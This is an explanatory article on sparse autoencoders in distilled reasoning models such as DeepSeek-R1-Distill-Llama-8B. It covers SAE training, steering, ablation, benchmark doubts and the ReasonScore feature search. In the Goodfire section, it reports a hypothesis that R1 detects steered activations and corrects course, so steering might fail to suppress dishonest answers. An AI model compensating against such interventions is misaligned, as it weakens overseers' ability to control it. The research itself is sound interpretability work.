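# Sparse autoencoder features in distilled reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B

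## Chains of thought, distillation and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a big learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name. Since 2025, several groups have applied SAEs to distilled reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which are small language models that learned to write long worked solutions by imitating a much larger model. These solutions contain many phrases like "wait" and "let me check". The groups found directions that become active around such phrases, but they disagree about whether those directions contribute to the reasoning or only respond to its wording.

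A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

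### Reasoning models and their students

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer, in which it tries a method, checks steps, and sometimes starts again. OpenAI's o1 began the trend in late 2024 but hid its chains of thought from users, whereas DeepSeek-R1 shows its own in full, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reported.

DeepSeek produced the behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose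 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and a set of words including "wait", "but", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek then built R1 through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly to fix R1-Zero's poor readability and mixing of English and Chinese.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, so few people can run it. DeepSeek therefore also trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, using supervised fine-tuning. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) defines this as training on fixed pairs of inputs and outputs. At each position in a finished text, the training raises the probability that the model assigns to the next token. The smaller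 models learned only from text that R1 wrote. Raschka, who writes the newsletter *Ahead of AI*, points out that this is not distillation in the traditional sense, in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution.

There were 804,745 such texts, about 600,000 of them reasoning samples. DeepSeek drew several responses per prompt from the R1 checkpoint saved after the first round of reinforcement learning, kept only the correct ones, and threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so, on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, came from the data pipeline of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. Of all the samples, 395,285 were on mathematics and 211,129 on code, and the average sample was more than 5,000 tokens long.

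One published sample illustrates what the students had to imitate. The problem is to find a whole number n, and the chain of thought derives a short formula for the quantity in question, then continues with "Wait, that seems too simplified." It lists the steps so far, identifies no errors, and reaches the correct answer, 12. A student that copies this text well will learn to write "wait" at such places, whether or not it has anything to check.

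To make the 8B student, DeepSeek trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on the data for two to three passes. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the distilled models had no reinforcement learning stage, although DeepSeek expected that one would improve them substantially, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the same account. Imitation alone produced a large gain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solves 50.4% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that does not reason in this way. Distillation also worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a smaller model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the same problems, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%.

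### How a sparse autoencoder takes a vector apart

A model's activations are hard to interpret one number at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space instead of its own coordinate. This works as long as only a few features are present at once. If the hypothesis holds, any activation vector x is roughly a sum of a few directions, and the task is to find the directions the network uses.

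An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns x into a list of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds x from that list. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, who trained an SAE on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, write the two steps as follows:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. In this SAE x has 4,096 entries and f(x) has 65,536, one for each feature in the dictionary. Column i of the decoder matrix, W_dec,i, is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is how strongly the feature is active at this token. Training adjusts the weights so as to minimise the loss

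L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖W_dec,i‖

averaged over a great many activations. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the vector and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, a charge on every active feature in proportion to its strength, with λ setting the price. Without the factor ‖W_dec,i‖, the length of the column, training could lower the penalty for nothing by halving every strength and doubling every column. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. That the resulting features often correspond to something nameable is an empirical finding, and one has to check it for each feature.

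A toy case with three dimensions and five features shows the trade. Let the offsets be zero, and let the directions, all of length 1, be

d1 = (1, 0, 0), d2 = (0, 1, 0), d3 = (0, 0, 1), d4 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d5 = (0, 0.6, 0.8).

The vector to rebuild is x = (1.3, 1.6, 1.0). Suppose the encoder computes (−0.4, −0.2, 1, 2, −0.1) before the ReLU. After it only two features are active, the third with strength 1 and the fourth with strength 2. The decoder adds them up:

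x̂ = 1·(0, 0, 1) + 2·(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0)

The squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.31. Features 1, 2 and 3 with strengths 1.3, 1.6 and 1.0 would rebuild x perfectly, but their penalty is 0.39, so the two-feature version has the lower loss. The penalty also makes the training objective favour strengths that are slightly too small. For example, lowering the third feature's strength from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty.

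That shrinkage is one reason for the other common designs. A Top-K SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets every strength below it to zero.

Two numbers usually accompany an SAE. L0 is the average count of active features per token (2 in the toy case). Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures:

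explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is the average over many tokens. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average vector every time. The SAE of Galichin and colleagues has an L0 of 86 and explains 68.5% of the variance, so nearly a third of what varies in that layer lies outside its dictionary's account.

However, high explained variance does not show that an SAE has learned the right dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types reached an explained variance of 71%, but three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while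 Top-K recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent. SAEs may do better or worse on real activations, but the result suggests that a feature in the dictionary may not be one the model has, and that the dictionary may well be missing some of the model's rare features.

### Labels, steering and ablation

The features of a trained SAE are numbered directions without names. To label a feature, researchers first run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages where the feature is strongest. If the top passages all show a writer going back over a calculation, "rechecking" is a natural first guess. Researchers also look at which tokens the feature makes more likely by raising their logits. Galichin and colleagues inspected 200 features by hand in this way.

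Because dictionaries contain tens of thousands of features, a language model often labels them. It reads a feature's top-activating passages and writes a one-sentence description. A second language model uses only this description to predict whether the feature will be active on new passages, and its accuracy becomes the feature's interpretability score. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* objects that a low score can result from either an obscure feature or a badly written description. Galichin and colleagues also labelled features by their effect on the text. They strengthened or weakened a feature while the model wrote, and had GPT-4o describe how the output changed. These labels may not agree with those based on what activates the feature.

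In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat any description of a feature as a hypothesis. They ask for evidence that includes hard negatives, which are passages that seem to have the described property but don't. For a feature labelled "the model doubts its last step", a good hard negative would be a story in which people wait for a bus, because it can use the word "wait" without expressing doubt.

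Strengthening a feature in this way is called steering. At a chosen layer, while the model is writing, the researcher replaces the activation x with

x' = x + γ · f_max · W_dec,i

Here f_max is the highest strength the feature reached on a sample of text, and γ sets how strongly to steer. Scaling by f_max makes the same γ comparable across features that normally activate at different strengths. Galichin and colleagues varied γ from −4 to 4 to produce their labels, and a negative value subtracts the feature's direction. In the toy case, if the fourth feature has an f_max of 5, steering with γ = 1 adds (3, 4, 0) and turns (1.3, 1.6, 1.0) into (4.3, 5.6, 1.0). Steering adds this vector at every token, including tokens where the feature would have been inactive.

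Ablation removes what is there:

x' = x − f_i(x) · W_dec,i

Removing the fourth toy feature leaves (0.1, 0, 1.0). Removal changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used both operations on distilled Qwen models, with a crosscoder (an SAE trained on two models at once) instead of an ordinary SAE.

Some experimenters instead ablate a feature by setting f_i to zero and replacing x with the decoder's reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that this also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so damage from the missing part can be mistaken for an effect of the feature. The formula above keeps the unexplained part in place, but edits made with it can still mislead. Steering can push the activation into a region the model never enters by itself, or activate a normally dormant pathway, and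 so change the output in a way that doesn't reflect how the model ordinarily works. Ablation can miss a real effect, because removing a feature the model uses may change nothing if a second pathway does the same job.

### Confidence in SAEs in 2026

In 2023 researchers applied SAEs to small transformers and found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among others. By 2024 Anthropic had scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had scaled them up to GPT-4. Researchers then grew disappointed with SAEs, mostly because simpler methods did as well or better on practical tasks.

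The most serious doubts now concern the scores used to evaluate SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues, five of whom had also worked on the SAE of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, trained SAEs on ordinary language models while holding parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted editing. A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own features. The comparison does not prove that trained SAEs learn nothing, because one of the restrictions is loose. It keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, which still lets training choose the direction of a component of length up to 0.6.

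*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard SAE test suite, and found two of its measures unfit for use because, at some settings, their scores got worse the longer an SAE trained. Automated interpretability scores were nearly the same on every run, but Chanin could not check them against a known truth because artificial activations have no accompanying text for a labeller to describe.

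SAEs have a mixed record as a means of control. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison of two methods for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat-tuned sibling of the 8B student, answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average residual-stream activations scored 84.5, and doing the same with SAE features scored 42.3, though the two methods worked at different layers. Wang et al. (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, found that among the features that steer best, interpretability and usefulness no longer correlate.

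Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks with measurable results. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga argues that the loss of faith in sparse autoencoders is an overcorrection. Lamsiyah and colleagues still see a use for them in exploration, when nobody knows beforehand which concept to look for, because a ready-made set of features gives researchers somewhere to start.

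## Why distilled reasoning models are a distinct object of study

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same architecture as its base model, so standard SAE methods run on it without changes. The results are harder to interpret, though, because the model generates so much text before it answers and learned to produce that text by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

### How the written text feeds back

A language model produces one token at a time and takes each new token as input for the next. Within the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result computed at layer 20 for one token can reach later tokens through attention only at layers above 20. It can get back to layer 1 only through the token the model writes. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than 32 layers can perform therefore has to go through the text.

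Every language model has this loop, but a distilled reasoning model repeats it thousands of times before answering. In tests by Galichin and colleagues, the 8B student generated an average of 3,900 tokens per problem on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), 7,900 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and 12,400 on AIME 2024.

They also tested whether the words themselves matter by barring the student from writing ten expressions while it reasoned, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "let me" and "therefore". Its score fell from 53.3% to 20.0% on AIME (from 16 of the 30 problems to 6) and from 93.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500. When they banned ten random words instead, the scores averaged 48.6% and 89.4%. So the student depends on being able to write these expressions, but the experiment doesn't show why. The student may need them to start a check. But it is also hard to write any argument without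 "therefore", and the ban may have forced the student to write text unlike anything in its training.

Each token the student writes becomes part of its input, which complicates experiments on features. Suppose steering a feature makes the student write "Wait" at token 800. The student then continues from a text containing "Wait", so the rest of the chain of thought may change even if the feature has no further role. An experimenter can separate the effect of the word from any further effect of the feature by inserting "Wait" by hand without steering.

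*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model. The experimenters asked it to explain everyday and technical tasks while steering it with an unrelated SAE feature, so that a question about probability might get an answer about body positions. Occasionally the model broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. Off-topic text was enough to trigger this correction without steering. When the unsteered model was given an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, against 2–3% for the steered model. A correction under steering therefore doesn't by itself show that the model detected the interference with its activations. An experiment on "wait" features in a distilled model needs the same unsteered control, because the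 model's chains of thought give it far more of its own text to react to.

### A base model for comparison

Llama-3.1-8B, the base model of the 8B student, has public weights, so researchers can feed the same chain of thought to both models. Because the input is identical, any difference in activations comes from the fine-tuning. The same comparison is possible with R1, but running R1 takes a lot of compute, and it went through several rounds of training after its base model, while the 8B student went through one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* also lists students built on Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 1.5B to 32B, so researchers can repeat the comparison across sizes and on a second model family.

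The comparison isn't perfectly clean. About a quarter of the fine-tuning texts were not reasoning samples, and the base model had no training as a chat assistant at all. Fine-tuning therefore taught the student to answer questions, to follow a format and to write in R1's style, along with whatever it taught about reasoning. A feature that exists only in the student could belong to any of these. (Researchers disagree about how many such features there are.)

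The ordinary chat-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would be a useful third model to compare. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published an SAE for it at layer 19 with an L0 of 91, the same layer and nearly the same sparsity as the SAE of Galichin and colleagues. A feature that appears in the student but in neither the base nor the chat version would be more likely to be specific to reasoning.

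### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In simplified form, the students' imitation and R1's reinforcement learning push up these quantities:

imitation: Σ_t log p(y_t | q, y_<t), where R1 wrote y

reinforcement learning: A(y) · Σ_t log p(y_t | q, y_<t), where the model itself wrote y

Here q is the question, y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the text before it, and p is the probability the model gives to that token. A(y) is positive if the attempt scored better than the model's other attempts at the same question, and negative if it scored worse.

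Distillation trains a model to imitate R1's text, and each "Wait" in that text gets the same weight whether or not the check that follows finds an error. The model may be able to predict the word from surface cues alone. In reinforcement learning, a word that doesn't affect the answer appears in both good and bad attempts, so the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel.

The contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation is easy to overstate. In reinforcement learning, the advantage A(y) applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless "Wait" in a successful solution is reinforced as strongly as the decisive step, and a habit can survive training without being useful. Imitation can also teach more than phrases. After "Wait", R1 sometimes identifies an actual mistake, and the student has to find that mistake to predict those tokens well.

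Distillation also differs from reinforcement learning in which mistakes the model is trained on. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, including the failed ones. The 8B student was trained on chains of thought written by a model more than eighty times its size, which presumably makes mistakes in different places than the student would.

The students' large gain in mathematics scores shows that they learned more than a style, but not that they learned to correct themselves, since better ordinary steps would also raise the scores. McKenzie and colleagues tested self-correction more directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of it and then steering the model off topic as before. After the training, the model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. The researchers treat this as the result of a single recipe, and their experiment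 differs from DeepSeek's distillation because the examples didn't come from R1 and the task was recovery from interference, not mathematics. Still, it shows that fine-tuning can make a model of this size and family produce the wording of a correction more often without making its corrections more successful. If a feature is active at "Wait" in a distilled model, the word alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has found an error.

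### Goodfire's experiments on the full R1

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) accompanied the earliest public SAEs for a reasoning model of R1's size and briefly describes how R1 responds to steering. Goodfire found features for behaviours such as backtracking, as well as two oddities it had not seen in non-reasoning models.

Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". For instance, when Goodfire used a division feature to try to swap the operation in "What is 1024 times 2?", it had to wait until R1 had finished the opening. More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that the opening was so common in R1's training that the model treats it as part of the prompt rather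 than the response.

Goodfire found some further evidence for this in R1's attention sinks, which it describes as tokens where the average activation is far stronger than normal. Models often have these sinks, usually at the very start of a response, but in R1 they also appeared towards the end of the "Okay, so…" opening. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports the more usual pattern in two Qwen3 models, where extremely large activations occurred mostly at the first token of the input. The late sinks fit the idea that R1 places the boundary after the opening, but they don't explain why steering before that boundary fails.

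If the hypothesis is right, the students should also resist steering in their opening words, because they trained on R1's text. Two pairs of transcripts that Galichin and colleagues published suggest that this effect may be weaker in the 8B student. Its responses begin "I need to determine" and "First, I need to understand" without steering, and "Okay, so" and "Alright, so" with it. If steering caused the change, it worked on the opening words, where it failed in R1. But models normally sample tokens at random, so two pairs could differ this way by chance. An experimenter who steers too early may see no change and wrongly conclude that the feature does nothing.

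The second oddity is that when some features were strengthened too far, R1 returned to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. An ordinary model steered with a feature for dogs writes more and more about dogs as the steering gets stronger, until its output becomes incoherent. Goodfire's example from R1 is a feature it labelled "Answer Quickly", which shortened the model's thinking about the meaning of life at some strengths. At higher strengths this effect disappeared, and the output became incoherent only when the feature was strengthened further.

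Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly detects when its activations are in a confused state and corrects course, and that training for reasoning may encourage this. If so, steering might fail to suppress dishonest answers because the model compensates for it. But the evidence is thin, and Goodfire says it had not systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it. A more mundane possibility is that later layers respond to a feature only within a certain range, so very strong steering has less effect than moderate steering.

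Recovery from steering is not unique to reasoning models, because Llama-3.3-70B sometimes does it too. McKenzie and colleagues collected 4,877 steered answers from it. The model explicitly restarted in 7.4% of them, and in 3.8% it restarted and did better. None of the models they tested restarted without steering, in 7,892 trials, and the four smaller ones, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recovered in fewer than 1% of steered answers. Setting 26 associated SAE features in the 70B model to zero cut the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, so these features contribute to restarts. The results differ partly from Goodfire's, because recovery was most common at intermediate strengths and stronger steering led to repetition rather than a return to normal behaviour.

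The evidence for the distilled 8B model is only indirect. Galichin and colleagues tried ten features on MATH-500 at strengths from 1 to 8 times the feature's maximum and settled on 1 to 3 as the range that changed the output without much damage. Their results give no sign of a return to normal at high strength. But they were looking for a setting that preserved accuracy, and such a search could easily miss an effect that only some features have. The present evidence doesn't justify assuming that the students inherited either oddity.

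### The text an SAE learns from

Goodfire also saw a strong shift in which features were active between the prompt, the chain of thought and the final response. This matters for training because an SAE learns only the directions that lower its loss on its training text. If that text contains no chains of thought, the SAE can omit directions that are active only in them without increasing its loss. Consistent with this, when Galichin and colleagues adapted an SAE to the distilled model using ordinary web text alone, it contained none of the 46 candidate reasoning features they had checked by hand.

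An SAE trained on a base model can still work after the model is fine-tuned. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, ran the residual-stream ones on the chat-tuned version with real chat histories, and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. But chat histories are closer to ordinary text than a 10,000-token chain of thought is, so this result doesn't justify using the base model's SAEs on the distilled student. Training SAEs on a mixture of general text and reasoning is safer, and both main sets of SAEs for the 8B student were trained this way.

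Galichin and colleagues trained their SAE on a billion tokens, half from chat conversations and half from R1's solutions to mathematics, science, coding and puzzle problems. They chose layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model, and trained SAEs at five nearby layers to test how much their results depended on that choice. Depending on the layer, 33.5–60.5% of their 200 top-scoring features had a close match there, compared with 15–41% of randomly chosen features. The top-scoring features are therefore not confined to layer 19, although many have no close match a few layers away.

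The other set is Llama Scope R1, by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. It dates from February 2025, according to the entry *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. The layer 23 version was trained on 400 million tokens of web text from SlimPajama and 400 million tokens of mathematical reasoning from OpenR1-Math, according to the configuration in Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*. Neuronpedia also hosts a layer 15 version trained on 800 million tokens of OpenR1-Math and no web text. Comparing versions trained on different mixtures at the same layer would directly measure how much the mixture matters.

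Other students have had less attention. EleutherAI offers an SAE for the 1.5B Qwen student but lists only educational web text as training data, so the SAE may well lack directions specific to chains of thought. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trains two SAEs on the 7B Qwen student, one on its chains of thought and the other on answers it gave when forced to leave its thinking section empty. The model is the same and only the kind of text differs, but features are numbered separately in each SAE and have to be matched between them.

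Goodfire released two SAEs for R1 itself, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. According to Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the mathematics SAE has 28,672 features, four times the 7,168 dimensions of R1's activations, with 128 active at once. Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for the general reasoning SAE and replaced it on 17 April 2025, so anyone using an older copy should check which file they have. Goodfire also lists an SAE from August 2025 for gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model by OpenAI.

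*Qwen-Scope*, the largest SAE release of 2026, covers none of these models. It has 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with an SAE at every layer. Six of the seven are base models, and all the SAEs were trained on samples of Qwen's pretraining data. They are useful for studying what a base model contains before reasoning training, but they are not a ready-made dictionary for a distilled student.

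| Model | SAEs | Layers | Features per SAE | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Galichin and colleagues | 19 (main SAE) | 65,536; L0 86; 68.5% of variance explained | Chat and R1 solutions |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama Scope R1, on Neuronpedia | Several, including 15, 21 and 23 | 32,768 | SlimPajama and OpenR1-Math, or OpenR1-Math alone |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | *Thinking vs. NoThinking* | 13 | 65,536 | Mathematics, with and without chains of thought |
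| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | EleutherAI | MLP of layer 10 in the published example | About 65,000 | Educational web text |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Goodfire | 37 | 28,672 (mathematics SAE) | Custom reasoning data; OpenR1-Math |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | He and colleagues | All 32 | About 32,000 or 128,000 | SlimPajama |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | *Qwen-Scope* | All | About 32,000 to 128,000 | Qwen pretraining data |

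### Short windows and long chains

Galichin and colleagues' SAE, the Llama Scope R1 SAE at layer 23, and the chain-of-thought SAE for the 7B student were all trained on windows of 1,024 tokens, but the student's chains of thought on AIME are twelve times as long.

A long text can be truncated or split to fit a short window, but both methods lose information. He and colleagues truncated texts to 1,024 tokens for the base model. An SAE trained this way on chains of thought would get the restatement of the problem and the first attempt at a solution, but not the return to an abandoned method at token 6,000 or the decision to stop checking and answer. Splitting the text keeps these later parts, but the model processes them without the problem or the earlier steps. If a piece begins with "Wait, I assumed x was positive", the input lacks the step where the model made that assumption, and the activations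 may differ from those in a real run.

He and colleagues measured how length alone affects an SAE. They ran SAEs trained on 1,024-token texts on 166 ordinary documents truncated to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. These increases are mild, which suggests that position itself is not the main problem. But the documents were not chains of thought, and average error is a poor measure of rare features, because a direction active on one token in 100,000 hardly affects the average, whether or not the SAE has learned it.

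The published quality scores can't resolve the question for the 8B student either, because Galichin and colleagues computed L0 and explained variance on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Calculating explained variance separately for each part of complete chains of thought would be an easy improvement.

Short windows also affect the labels. Neuronpedia collects the example passages for its Llama Scope R1 features from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. A passage of this length can show the word "wait" but often omits the earlier step that the model goes back to. Someone labelling features from such passages may be unable to tell a feature that tracks doubt about an earlier result from one that tracks the word "wait".

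## How candidate reasoning features are found

The SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained on the 8B student has 65,536 features, too many to inspect one by one. They therefore scored every feature by how active it is near words like "wait" and "perhaps", and inspected only the highest-scoring ones. A feature that passes such a filter is a candidate reasoning feature. The score shows that the feature is more active around certain text, but not why. Other researchers select candidates by comparing a feature's activity on two kinds of text, or by checking which words it makes more likely.

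This search can only find features that are in the dictionary, and the published figures for the dictionary's completeness differ. The variance explained is 68.5% in the preprint and 84.2%, at nearly the same L0, in the version that Galichin and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026.

### Ten reasoning words

The score is partly inspired by research on classroom discussion, which treats certain words as signs that speakers are exploring an idea. Galichin and colleagues hypothesize that such words in a model's output mark moments when the model is reasoning internally.

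To find the words, they used OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset of problems with R1's chains of thought. For the same problems they collected R1's text and the reference solutions, which are formal and go step by step. They then ranked each word by

p_think − p_solution

where p_think is the word's frequency in R1's text and p_solution its frequency in the reference solutions. Both sets of texts solve the same problems, so mathematical terms should largely cancel out. But a difference of this kind favours words that are common everywhere. If one word rises from 3% to 4% of the text and "hmm" rises from 0% to 0.2%, the first word ranks higher (these numbers are invented). The researchers therefore dropped words that are very frequent in Google Books, and chose the final list by hand from the rest.

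The ten expressions on the list are "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". "But" was too frequent to pass the filter, but the researchers kept it because earlier research links it to reasoning. They counted "but" and "another" only when capitalised, since the lowercase forms appear mostly outside reasoning. The list therefore depends a good deal on human judgement. The distilled model depends on being able to write these expressions, but a feature that responds to one of them could still be detecting only the word itself.

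### The ReasonScore formula

Galichin and colleagues then mark a window around every occurrence of a listed word, from two tokens before it to three tokens after. In R1's "Wait, that seems too simplified", the window contains the last two tokens of the previous sentence, then "Wait", the comma, "that" and "seems". They use a window because they expect a reasoning feature to be active just before and during a change of direction.

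The window also mixes two kinds of feature. Features active at the token just before "Wait" could help cause the model to write it, while those active at "Wait" itself can only affect what follows, because the word is already in the input.

Each feature then gets the score

ReasonScore_i = in_i · H_i^α − out_i

Here in_i is feature i's share of all feature activation inside the windows. To compute it, one takes the feature's average strength over the tokens inside the windows and divides by the sum of these averages for all 65,536 features. The quantity out_i is the same share for the tokens outside the windows. H_i is an entropy, which measures how evenly the feature spreads over the ten words:

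H_i = −(1 / log 10) · Σ_r p_i(r) log p_i(r)

For each word r, p_i(r) is the feature's average strength in the windows around that word, divided by the sum of the feature's averages for all ten words. H_i is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. The exponent α, which Galichin and colleagues set to 0.7, controls how much the score falls when a feature is active around only a few of the words.

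A hypothetical feature that accounts for 2% of the activation inside the windows and 0.2% outside, with an entropy of 0.9, has a score of 0.02 × 0.9^0.7 − 0.002 = 0.02 × 0.929 − 0.002, or about 0.0166. The table keeps the two shares fixed and varies only how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the words.

| Invented feature | H | H^0.7 | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active around one word only | 0 | 0 | −0.0020 |
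| Equally active around two words | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.0066 |
| Equally active around five words | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.0136 |
| Active around all ten, somewhat unevenly | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.0166 |
| Equally active around all ten | 1 | 1 | 0.0180 |

The entropy term is meant to remove features that respond to a single word. It does so in the ideal case, but some may get through in real text because the windows overlap. In "But wait, maybe", a feature that responds only to "wait" is also active inside the windows around "but" and "maybe". If such overlaps leave the feature with 82% of its distribution on "wait" and 2% on each of the other nine words, its entropy is 0.38 and its score is 0.0081, which is higher than the score of the feature equally active around two words.

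The score also subtracts the outside share rather than dividing by it, which favours strong features over selective ones. A feature with 3% of the activation inside the windows and 1% outside, again with an entropy of 0.9, scores 0.0179. This is higher than the first example's 0.0166, although this feature is only three times as prominent near the words as elsewhere, compared with ten times for the first.

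Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens of OpenThoughts-114k and kept the top 0.3% of features, about 200. The sorted scores have no natural break at that point. They chose this cutoff because they could review 200 features by hand. They acknowledge that the window size and α need further testing.

### From 200 features to 46

For each of the 200 features, the researchers examined passages from OpenThoughts-114k where it was active and the tokens whose logits it raised. They accepted a feature if the concept they had in mind was reliably present whenever the feature was active, the feature was active in varied reasoning tasks, and it affected the logits of words recognisably linked to reasoning. This left 46 good candidates. The researchers could not confidently classify the other features because the activation patterns were ambiguous.

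The researchers describe three kinds of behaviour among the 46 features. Uncertainty covers hesitation and provisional statements. Exploration covers passages where the model considers several possibilities or connects ideas. Reflection covers passages where it re-evaluates an earlier step.

For the labels based on steering, GPT-4o worked from 30 examples per feature and then sorted the features into groups, which the researchers reviewed. It put five features into a mixed class called "Other Behavior". The largest groups, with eight features each, concern the depth of the reasoning, the organisation of the answer and the elaboration of concepts. Self-correction has five features and the exploration of several methods has two. (The published list has a small inconsistency. It contains 51 different features, and 46 only if one leaves out the mixed class, although the text counts the mixed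 five among the 46.)

Galichin and colleagues single out four features as examples. The passages in this table are invented to illustrate the hand-assigned labels.

| Feature | Label by hand | Invented passage of this kind | GPT-4o's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61104 | Uncertainty | "Hmm, maybe the angle is in degrees, I'm not sure." | Semantic elaboration and conceptual depth |
| 25953 | Exploration | "Alternatively, I could count the cases where it fails." | Self-correction and backtracking |
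| 4395 | Reflection | "Wait, let me go back to the second step." | Reasoning depth and thoroughness |
| 46691 | Reflection | "However, I assumed earlier that x was positive." | Edge cases and constraints |

The two labels for feature 4395 fit together well, because GPT-4o placed it in a group that includes repeated attempts and self-correction. The labels for feature 61104 don't fit as well, because the feature is active in hesitant passages, but GPT-4o placed it among features that add analogies and discussions of trade-offs when strengthened. Both labels could be right, but "uncertainty feature" would then describe the context in which the feature is typically active, with little information about its role.

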